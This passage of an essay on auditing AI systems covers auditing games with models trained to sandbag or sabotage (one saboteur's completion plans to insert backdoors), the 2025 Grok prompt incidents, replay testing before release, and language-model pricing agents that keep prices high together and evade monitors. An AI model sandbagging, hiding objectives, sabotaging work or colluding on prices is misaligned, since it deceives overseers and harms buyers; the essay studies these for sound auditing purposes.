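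The model's activations still held some evidence of its hidden objective. One feature of a general-purpose sparse autoencoder activated both where the model acted on its biases and in the invented documents about them. It also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditing team to the objective.

A model can also give a false account without hiding anything. In the frank reply about odds, the model cited an Oxford study from December 2024 that did not exist. The reply accurately reflected what the model had learned, but anyone who relied on it would have been misled about reward models in general. Checking the claim meant looking for the study itself or for the invented documents in the training data.

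What auditors can find out by questioning a model therefore depends on what the model could have learned. Questioning GPT-4o might well have revealed that OpenAI's guidelines discouraged flattery. The hospital algorithm contained no information about the purpose of the care programme, so no method of questioning it could have revealed that purpose. No model can learn in training about decisions that people make afterwards, such as which job to use it for.

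### What a clean audit is worth

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the work on activation differences, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current line of interpretability research is likely to give high confidence that a model is safe. He still favours using interpretability, because behavioural tests are also unreliable and the two methods can catch different problems.

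The recent successes do not refute this, because finding one fault is easier than establishing that a model has none. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of the faults, the best overall rate in AuditBench, without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a fault is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

If auditors detect faults 22.2% of the time, the average rate for the hardest group of AuditBench models, an audit that finds nothing only slightly lowers the probability that the model has a fault, to about 8%. A specific fault that the auditor can demonstrate is much stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

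Auditors have also lost a game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, under certain conditions. According to a summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the auditors received two such models and three harmless ones. They classified only one of the five correctly using behavioural tests and probes for deception, and two after fine-tuning the models. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few for an exact estimate, but the methods were not reliable. Better tools will not solve every case, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted faults are provably infeasible to find.

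Audits work better when a model doesn't try to hide its objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent tested these and two harmless versions in about 2,100 conversations. Given two hours with the results, a human auditor identified all five correctly. The agent's own report and scores had exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the others' sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of them.

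The auditor still missed some of the evidence. Given only the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the saboteur models completed the sentence with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

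## A chatbot changed by its instructions while its weights stayed the same

The saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained had different weights from the harmless ones, so there was a difference for an auditor to find. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. When it went wrong in May and July 2025, its weights may have been the same as when it behaved normally. Both times, xAI blamed the instructions given to the model.

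### Questions about baseball, answers about South Africa

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt. Users who asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service then got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Elon Musk had helped to spread. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply on the same topic. Chatbot answers usually vary, but these made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded them. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the episode lasted a few hours.

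xAI explained the episode nearly two days after the change. It said that the employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had circumvented the review process for prompts. It did not publish the wording. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*. A chatbot can report its system prompt because the prompt is part of its input, but it can also invent an instruction, so the reply was only a clue.

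A similar incident had happened in February, when Grok's instructions included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, VentureBeat reported. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

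### Sixteen hours in July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok singled out a Jewish surname and then answered questions about it with antisemitic stereotypes. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, Grok named Hitler.

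xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code that prepares Grok's input. The update unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

To find the cause, staff ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see whether the fault disappeared. They identified three passages in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already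 in the thread. The company removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* puts it. Musk was less consistent. He first said that Grok had been too compliant with users, then blamed a "system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. On 12 July, the day after xAI's explanation, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reproduces the post. The foundation model is the underlying network, so Musk was now blaming the part that xAI had cleared.

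Outsiders had doubts too. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training "would more likely explain this than a system prompt". The historian Angus Johnston disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok into these posts, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting from users, which the instruction to match the tone of a thread doesn't easily explain.

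Journalists first suspected a different line, which xAI had added to the published prompt on Sunday 6 July and removed on Tuesday. The line was an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI later blamed other lines, and the timing fits its account fairly well, since the posts peaked a few hours after the code update, when the published line had already been there for two days. xAI also restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July, so it evidently didn't consider the published line the main cause.

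Even if xAI was right about the instructions, its ablations could not rule out a fault in the model. If removing a line stops the posts, the model produced them only with that line, but another model might have followed the same line by being blunt about films or football. Testing several companies' models with the same instructions and threads from X would show how much of the fault was particular to Grok.

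### One model with several prompts

The New York Times ran something close to the same-weights test on Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters sent Grok 41 political questions through its developer interface (API), together with the system prompts that xAI had used on X at different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

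If the API supplied the same model each time, the prompts alone produced that difference. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted more than half the answers to the right but about a third to the left, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The answers that moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An instruction's effect therefore depends on the model that receives it, and someone who reads only the prompt may predict that effect badly.

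xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, which gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. An auditor who tested that version and assumed that the chatbot on X behaved in the same way would have missed the slant.

On xAI's account, Grok's weights were the same on the evening of 13 May as they were the next morning, after an employee had edited its prompt at 3:15 a.m. Inspecting the weights would have given the same results both times, although Grok worked normally before the edit and failed after it. Inspection also could not have predicted the edit. An inspector could still have learned how readily the model follows such instructions by running it with many different prompts and recording how often it raises irrelevant topics or praises extremists. But the inspector would have had to think of the right prompts, and a request to keep replies engaging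 does not look dangerous.

A rough calculation separates what the two kinds of evidence contribute:

bad replies = hours in force × replies per hour × share of replies that are bad under those instructions

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies an hour, of which 0.01% are bad under its normal instructions and 5% are bad under faulty ones. If the faulty instructions are in force for 16 hours, the chatbot produces 8,000 bad replies in that time, nearly as many as the 8,744 it produces in the rest of the year. Testers can estimate the 5% rate from the model, but they need the company's deployment records to find out how long the faulty instructions were in force.

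### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how the model will be used. They are mainly concerned with misuse, where a user can hide their purpose from the model. A student can request an essay without saying it is homework, and someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing later. A model that refused every such request would also refuse a lot of harmless work, so they want the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners that catch phishing, to be outside the model.

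They think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents and cases of toxic output. The reply to their essay mentioned earlier argues that the model is sometimes the right place to intervene, and adds that choosing where to intervene takes skill and care.

The July incident supports the reply. The model had the user's question, and no further context would have made its answer acceptable, because a public chatbot should not recommend Hitler as a solution to anything. A model that reliably refused to do so would not have written the worst posts, whatever had happened to its instructions. It could have refused without rejecting the instructions themselves, since it is reasonable to ask a chatbot on a social network to keep a conversation engaging.

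The change in May is a harder case. Grok's reply to Golbeck began by calling the claim of white genocide "highly controversial", so it did not simply endorse the claim, but it still raised the subject under a photo of a dog show. A model could be trained to ignore instructions to bring up irrelevant topics, but operators sometimes have good reasons for them. An airline might want its chatbot to mention a strike to every customer, including those who ask only about luggage. The main thing wrong with the change was that xAI had not approved it, and a model can't tell from an instruction's text whether the company approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well here because that information was in xAI's records.

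A developer can use both remedies under either position. In the calculation above, stopping the faulty instructions after 2 hours instead of 16 cuts the number of bad replies from 8,000 to 1,000. Using a more resistant model, with a bad reply rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, cuts it to 800. Doing both cuts it to 100.

A model that resisted instructions in general would also resist the quick repairs that developers make through prompts, such as OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins. xAI also used a prompt to correct Grok 4, which it released a day after the July posts. When users asked this model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI told it in the prompt not to do this, as a temporary repair, and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports.

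### Controlling and publishing instructions

Change control is the standard engineering practice of requiring approval for every change and recording who made it. xAI had a review process in May, but an employee could get around it. A stronger control would block any system prompt from going live without a second person's approval. It would also log each version and when it was in use, so investigators could match the first bad reply to a change within minutes.

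Controlling the prompt file would probably not have been enough in July, because the outdated instructions arrived through a code update. It is safer to log the complete text that reaches the model, after the software has assembled it from the prompt, the thread and anything else. Redwood Research's proposal to read the exact input of the reward code, described earlier, rests on the same reasoning. In both cases, the software's behavior differed from its written design.

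When companies publish their prompts, outsiders can check them too. After xAI corrected Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, the programmer Simon Willison could find the new line, that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", in the public record of changes. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that published their system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

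A published prompt may omit some of the instructions in force, as the July incident suggests. It can also lack a history of changes. When xAI released the code and prompts for its programming tool Grok Build in 2026, Willison noted that the whole release was a single entry, so nobody could see how the code had developed. In May 2025, the researcher Renée DiResta warned that xAI's publication of its prompts might prove to be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. DiResta also wanted companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to the news or an executive's decision, and to keep audit trails for outputs.

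### Monitoring replies and testing the whole system

Monitoring live replies can catch a fault however it got into the system. The May fault should have been easy to detect automatically, because Grok kept bringing up South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. A program that counts topics and compares each reply with its question would have registered a sudden jump in off-topic mentions of South Africa. It would not have needed any information about prompts, or a list of sensitive subjects that included South Africa.

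xAI noticed the posts on the morning of July 8, but the faulty instructions remained in force until about 3 p.m. The company removed posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, according to Reuters' *Musk’s AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025). The monitoring xAI promised in May, if it was in place, did not end the incident quickly. Monitoring works much better when staff have agreed in advance how many bad replies justify switching the chatbot off or restoring the previous version.

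Testing the whole system before the update was released could have prevented the July posts. A developer can run the assembled system, with its real prompt and code, on saved conversations, including hostile threads. xAI's ablations were a test of this kind, but xAI ran them after the harm. The Times's method would not have been an adequate substitute, because sending an old prompt through the API leaves out the code that added the faulty lines.

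### Replaying real conversations before release

The hard part of such a test is choosing the conversations. In 2026, OpenAI reported on a method that takes them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), and it works as follows:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow this, and remove identifying information.
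2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds.
5. After release, the researchers make the same counts on real traffic and compare them with the predictions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Half of its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, a typical prediction might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

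For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but flagged nearly all of the traditional tests.

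For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Replay is still useful because a developer mostly needs warning of large changes, but this result is a reason not to rely on its exact figures.

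The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why predictions failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings. These caused most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that replay generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

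Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they did when a new model replaced it. The researchers cannot attribute this to users alone, because OpenAI was updating system prompts during the same period. A log of those updates would help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the users.

Replay is very poor at detecting rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The audit would still have to recognise that case among a million replies. In their formal test of whether the audit had missed anything new, Williams and colleagues assumed that it would reliably notice a problem only if there were at least ten examples. OpenAI therefore continues to use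 adversarial tests aimed at rare and severe failures.

OpenAI used replay to compare models, but a developer could also keep the model fixed and replay conversations with a new prompt or new code. If xAI had tested the July update by replaying real threads from X through its full production software, it would have had a good chance of seeing the extremist replies before release. Replay would not have helped in May, because an employee who can bypass prompt review can also bypass replay. Replay also tests one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long exchange or arises when several AI systems respond to one another.

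## Pricing agents that kept prices high together

The harm from software that sets a shop's prices can depend on the software its competitor uses, whereas Grok's worst replies would have been bad whatever other chatbots were doing. In simulated markets, AI agents that did what their owners asked have kept prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

### Two sellers that could not talk

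Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models compete as sellers of similar products for 300 periods. In each period both agents set a price at the same time, and a formula determined how many units seller 1 sold:

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 represents people who buy from neither seller. Each unit cost the seller 1 to supply. Each agent received both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous period, but not the formula.

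Two benchmark prices help to interpret the results. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit from about 22 to 34 per period and reduces total sales from about 94 units to 73, because some buyers go without at the higher price.

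The researchers told each agent that its top priority was long-run profit. They did not mention cooperating with the competitor or punishing price cuts. In one version of the instructions, they ended with a warning against actions that "undermine profitability". In another, they encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

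Fish and colleagues first ran the experiment with GPT-4 around the start of 2024. Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 with the second version and significantly higher with the first, which sometimes led to prices above 1.92. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the remark about lower prices added no new information, and the change of emphasis was apparently enough to move prices.

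Newer models behave similarly to GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version, the average price was 1.79. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in a similar market. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured about 98% of the extra profit available from moving to the monopoly price, and GPT-5 captured 56%. With three sellers, the figures fell to 36% and 27%. Most of the smaller open models instead competed so hard that they earned less than they would have at the competitive price.

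### Why matching a price cut can keep prices high

Suppose sellers A and B each pay 2 per unit, and A sells 14 − 2p_A + p_B units. B's sales follow the same rule with the prices swapped. A's profit is

(p_A − 2) × (14 − 2p_A + p_B)

which is highest when p_A = (18 + p_B) / 4. If both sellers follow this rule, they end up at 6, the competitive price. If they always charge the same price p, each earns (p − 2)(14 − p), which is highest at 8. To keep the example simple, let them choose only between these two prices.

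| | B charges 8 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 8 | A earns 36, B earns 36 | A earns 24, B earns 40 |
| A charges 6 | A earns 40, B earns 24 | A earns 32, B earns 32 |

In a single period, A earns more by charging 6 whatever B charges. But suppose B starts at 8 and then copies A's previous price. If A cuts to 6 and stays there, it earns 40 once and 32 in every later period. Over ten periods that totals 328, compared with 360 if A stays at 8. Cutting for one period and then returning to 8 doesn't help either, because A earns 40 + 24 = 64 over the two periods instead of 72.

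A still has to care about the future. If it values each period's profit at δ times the one before, staying at 8 forever is at least as good as cutting permanently when

36 / (1 − δ) ≥ 40 + 32δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Theory therefore predicts lower prices from impatient sellers. Fish and colleagues tried adding an instruction that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but GPT-4's average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689). The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

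### The same agent with a different rival

Suppose A uses the copying rule. If B uses it too, both charge 8 indefinitely. If B maximizes only its current-period profit, it always charges 6, and A copies it from the second period onward. A's program is the same in both markets, but buyers pay 8 in one and 6 in the other.

Each owner wanted profit, told its agent to pursue it and got more of it, so neither agent alone shows outer or inner misalignment in the usual sense. A model's developer might object on the buyers' behalf but would struggle to identify a wrong action, since a seller is normally free to charge 8. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between the firms, and these agents made none.

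Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how prices changed when an agent faced different rivals. The agent was an open DeepSeek model told to value future profit highly. When it faced a copy of itself, prices settled 22% above the competitive level, and replacing the copy with a smaller version of the same model made almost no difference (21%). Prices were 10% above the competitive level when the rival was a copy told to maximise immediate profit, and only 2% to 8% above it when the rival was a Q-learning program, an older kind of software that learns prices by trial and error.

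The agent had the same weights and instructions each time, so inspecting it could not have shown how much buyers would overpay. Changing the rival does not always bring prices down to the competitive level, though. With GPT-5-mini, prices were 57% above that level when both agents were patient and 36% above it when only one was.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, takes a view closer to the opposing side in the debate over model safety, concluding that collusion "is a property of the model". The experiment had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used each company's cheapest model and measured collusion as

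(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Collusion score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
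| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The first four rows support Lee's conclusion, because the market and instructions were the same and only the model changed. An inspector could have found part of the reason in a single agent, since every Claude seller opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini seller at 3.00. But the result also depended on which models were selling together, since the market with two Claude and two GPT sellers scored far below the market with four Claude sellers. Results in that mixed market also varied widely. Of its 20 runs, six ended near monopoly profit and three ended with prices below cost.

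*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate when they should, despite sharing goals. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't. Pricing agents that keep prices high together are colluding in this sense, and the paper's example of collusion is pricing software at German petrol stations. The paper also links that case to "emergent agency", in which a group acts toward a goal that none of its members has. The two copying sellers fit this description because together they price like a monopolist.

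Parties that don't compete with each other can also collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which an online platform and its sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants.

### What the agents wrote

Fish and colleagues looked for plans to punish price cuts and for reasoning about price wars, either of which would make the pricing agents easier for an inspector to catch. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one.

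To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influenced prices, but a monitor searching for "price war" would have found the phrase in fewer than 3 sentences per 1,000.

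The evidence that agents punished price cuts was weaker. With the first version of the instructions, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, rather than matching the full cut as in the worked example. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to about half of new undercuts early on, but to only 18% and 22% after period 30. Prices can evidently stay high because sellers rarely cut them, which leaves little punishment for an inspector to find.

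Counting mentions of collusion in the sellers' notes would have been misleading in Lee's markets. DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion in 34% of cases, more than Claude's (21%) or Gemini's (23%), but a market of DeepSeek sellers was much more competitive than one of Claude or Gemini sellers. GPT's notes mentioned it in only 0.1% of cases, yet buyers facing four GPT sellers paid the highest average price. Lee attributes GPT's high prices to a rule of staying close to the other sellers' prices, which let prices drift upward even past the most profitable level.

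Lee and Park compared the factors that models said influenced their prices with the factors that statistically did. Models that gave more accurate accounts did not collude less, so a monitor looking for dishonest reasoning would be of little use. Reading the reasoning could still help, because the Claude models described a cooperative intent and then priced accordingly. A reader who knew that cooperation between competitors was the problem could have spotted it.

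Asking the model beforehand is less promising. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would help a seller collude, its answer was no. Two competing merchants could each rely on that answer in good faith, and their pricing agents could still keep prices high together.

Transcripts are much more informative when agents can talk to each other. According to a forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction. One model proposed a common price with "no undercutting", and an auditor could tell from that message alone that something was wrong.

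### Reading several agents at once

Inspectors can also look inside the agents. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports adding steering vectors to a pricing agent's activations to push it toward a chosen behaviour, then measuring the effects on its prices and reasoning. The paper argues that agents should be certified before they make market decisions.

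Examining one agent may not be enough, because an auditor often doesn't know which agents are colluding. A set of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 26 for five agents and 1,013 for ten. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, attached a probe to each agent, compared ways of combining the scores, and found that no single method was best across all their tests. If two agents in ten collude, the highest scores may stand out while the average barely moves. The average is more useful when all ten collude but each gives only a faint signal.

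Probes worked well when researchers had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which players secretly signalled information about the cards. For each of four open models, the best method separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. Claude models that read only the transcripts could not do so without examples of the signalling code.

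The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being instructed to, which is how pricing agents come to collude. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes. An agent told to cheat presumably represents that it is cheating, but one that keeps its price at 1.79 because the last ten periods went well may not.

### Testing agents with varied rivals

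Developers can test a pricing agent more directly by putting it in simulated markets with different competitors and comparing the resulting prices with a known competitive price. The number of possible markets grows quickly with the number of models. Four sellers choosing among four models can form 35 different markets, of which Lee tested 11, and four sellers choosing among ten models can form 715.

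The number of sellers also affects prices, but adding sellers does not always lower them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek agents, three sellers raised prices 36% above the competitive level, a larger increase than with two sellers. Five sellers raised them by only 3%.

The test also has to reproduce how the firm will use the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that competing agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period using the full price history. When agents instead received summaries and periodically assigned probabilities to a range of prices, competition drove prices down. The researchers conclude that auditing the prompt and the underlying model is not enough. The language of the prompt may also matter, since *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026)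 reports different outcomes in English and Portuguese.

Simulations can also test remedies. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices set by two patient agents fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. But Lee describes another 2026 experiment, in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Outside enforcement reduced collusion in that experiment, but a prohibition in the prompt did not. A firm also has little incentive to add an instruction that lowers its profits.

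In a simulation, a tester can pause the market, make up a price cut by the competitor and record the agent's response. This test can reveal that the agent copies its competitor's price, even if no competitor has ever cut its price. Lee and Park warn that the test may fail with agents that recognise it and adapt. Copying is not a fault in itself, since an agent that copies will charge the competitive price when its competitor does.

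### Screening real prices

Regulators can look for the harm in actual prices without access to anyone's model. They might look for prices that stay above the competitive level, or for margins that rise as a market becomes more concentrated. But nobody knows the competitive price in a real market, where demand does not follow a formula chosen by a researcher and a high price may reflect high costs.

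Comparing markets before and after firms adopt pricing software helps with this. The best-known case is the German petrol market, where the software predated language models. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. A margin is price minus cost, so a rise in the wholesale price of petrol would not explain this. The pattern is also what would be expected if the harm comes from the combination of the two stations' software, and testing either station's software alone could have missed it.

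Screening can show that buyers are overpaying without showing which seller is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers did the most to keep prices high, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator who targeted the most profitable seller would have picked one that was following Gemini's lead.

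## Who gets to examine labels, rewards and deployments

Regulators can screen petrol prices from public data, but OpenAI and Anthropic held the records that explained the goblins, the Russian replies and the exposed reasoning. Both companies investigated themselves and chose what to publish. Outsiders can check these accounts, or look for faults the companies missed, only as far as their access allows.

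### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as being able to see the probability of each possible next token. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

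Inspecting a model requires white-box access or something close to it, while auditing labels and pipelines requires outside-the-box access. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of auditing techniques, no amount of access to the model alone lets an auditor evaluate the developer's data or methods.

White-box access can still settle questions that output testing leaves open. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. Testing its outputs can find examples, but finding none proves little. Casper and colleagues point out that if no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this. The auditor would need the preference data to learn whether raters had rewarded such answers.

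| What the auditor can examine | Question it can answer | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How does the system respond to inputs the auditor chooses? | Reporters sent Grok the same questions with different prompts |
| Weights and activations | Which cue or goal does the model follow? | The CoinRun agent's critic valued the end wall |
| Labels, with separate outcome data | Does the label measure the intended target, and for whom? | Equally ill Black and white patients had different bills |
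| Reward signals, scoring code and environments | What did training reward, and what could the scoring code read? | One reward signal favoured goblins |
| Deployment records | Which instructions were in force, and what was the system's job? | An employee edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. |

Knowing how a developer built a system also helps an auditor choose what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people rated the answers, the auditor can look for biases that group might have passed on. Internal test results show which problems the developer has already looked for, so the auditor can focus on others.

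### One dataset, many models

Access to the training data alone would not be enough either. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that models trained on the same data may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The result also depends on the objective, the network's design, the training settings and the random starting weights. In CoinRun, one agent could learn to get the coin and another to run right, and both would score perfectly on the same training levels.

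Similarly, an auditor who read every rating in the invented GPT-4o example would not know whether training had favoured candour or flattery, because that depended on the weight the company gave the thumbs signal.

Cen and Alur describe a badly chosen weight in Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of the feed's objectives gave emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times as much weight as likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the objective could have questioned the weight in 2017.

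The training procedure doesn't determine the model's behaviour by itself either, so Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained system. This access provides evidence about the particular system that people will use. They also argue that auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline, partly because an audit designed around one developer's pipeline is hard to reuse. Casper and colleagues emphasise what black-box audits miss, but their position is compatible with Cen and Alur's minimum because it concerns what a rigorous audit needs.

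Outputs can reveal a lot when an auditor has good data from another source to compare them with. The chart that exposed the hospital algorithm's bias needed only the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records. But no comparable set of records shows whether a chatbot's advice was good for the people who received it.

### What outside evaluators had by late 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested language models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes such tests on early versions of its models, beginning with GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version comes too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

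The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, assesses the risk that misaligned AI agents pose inside the companies that develop them. According to the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies could redact information or withdraw from the study. METR states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes. METR had much more access than outsiders usually got, but it was studying how the companies use their agents, and a chain of thought does not show how the reward code scored it.

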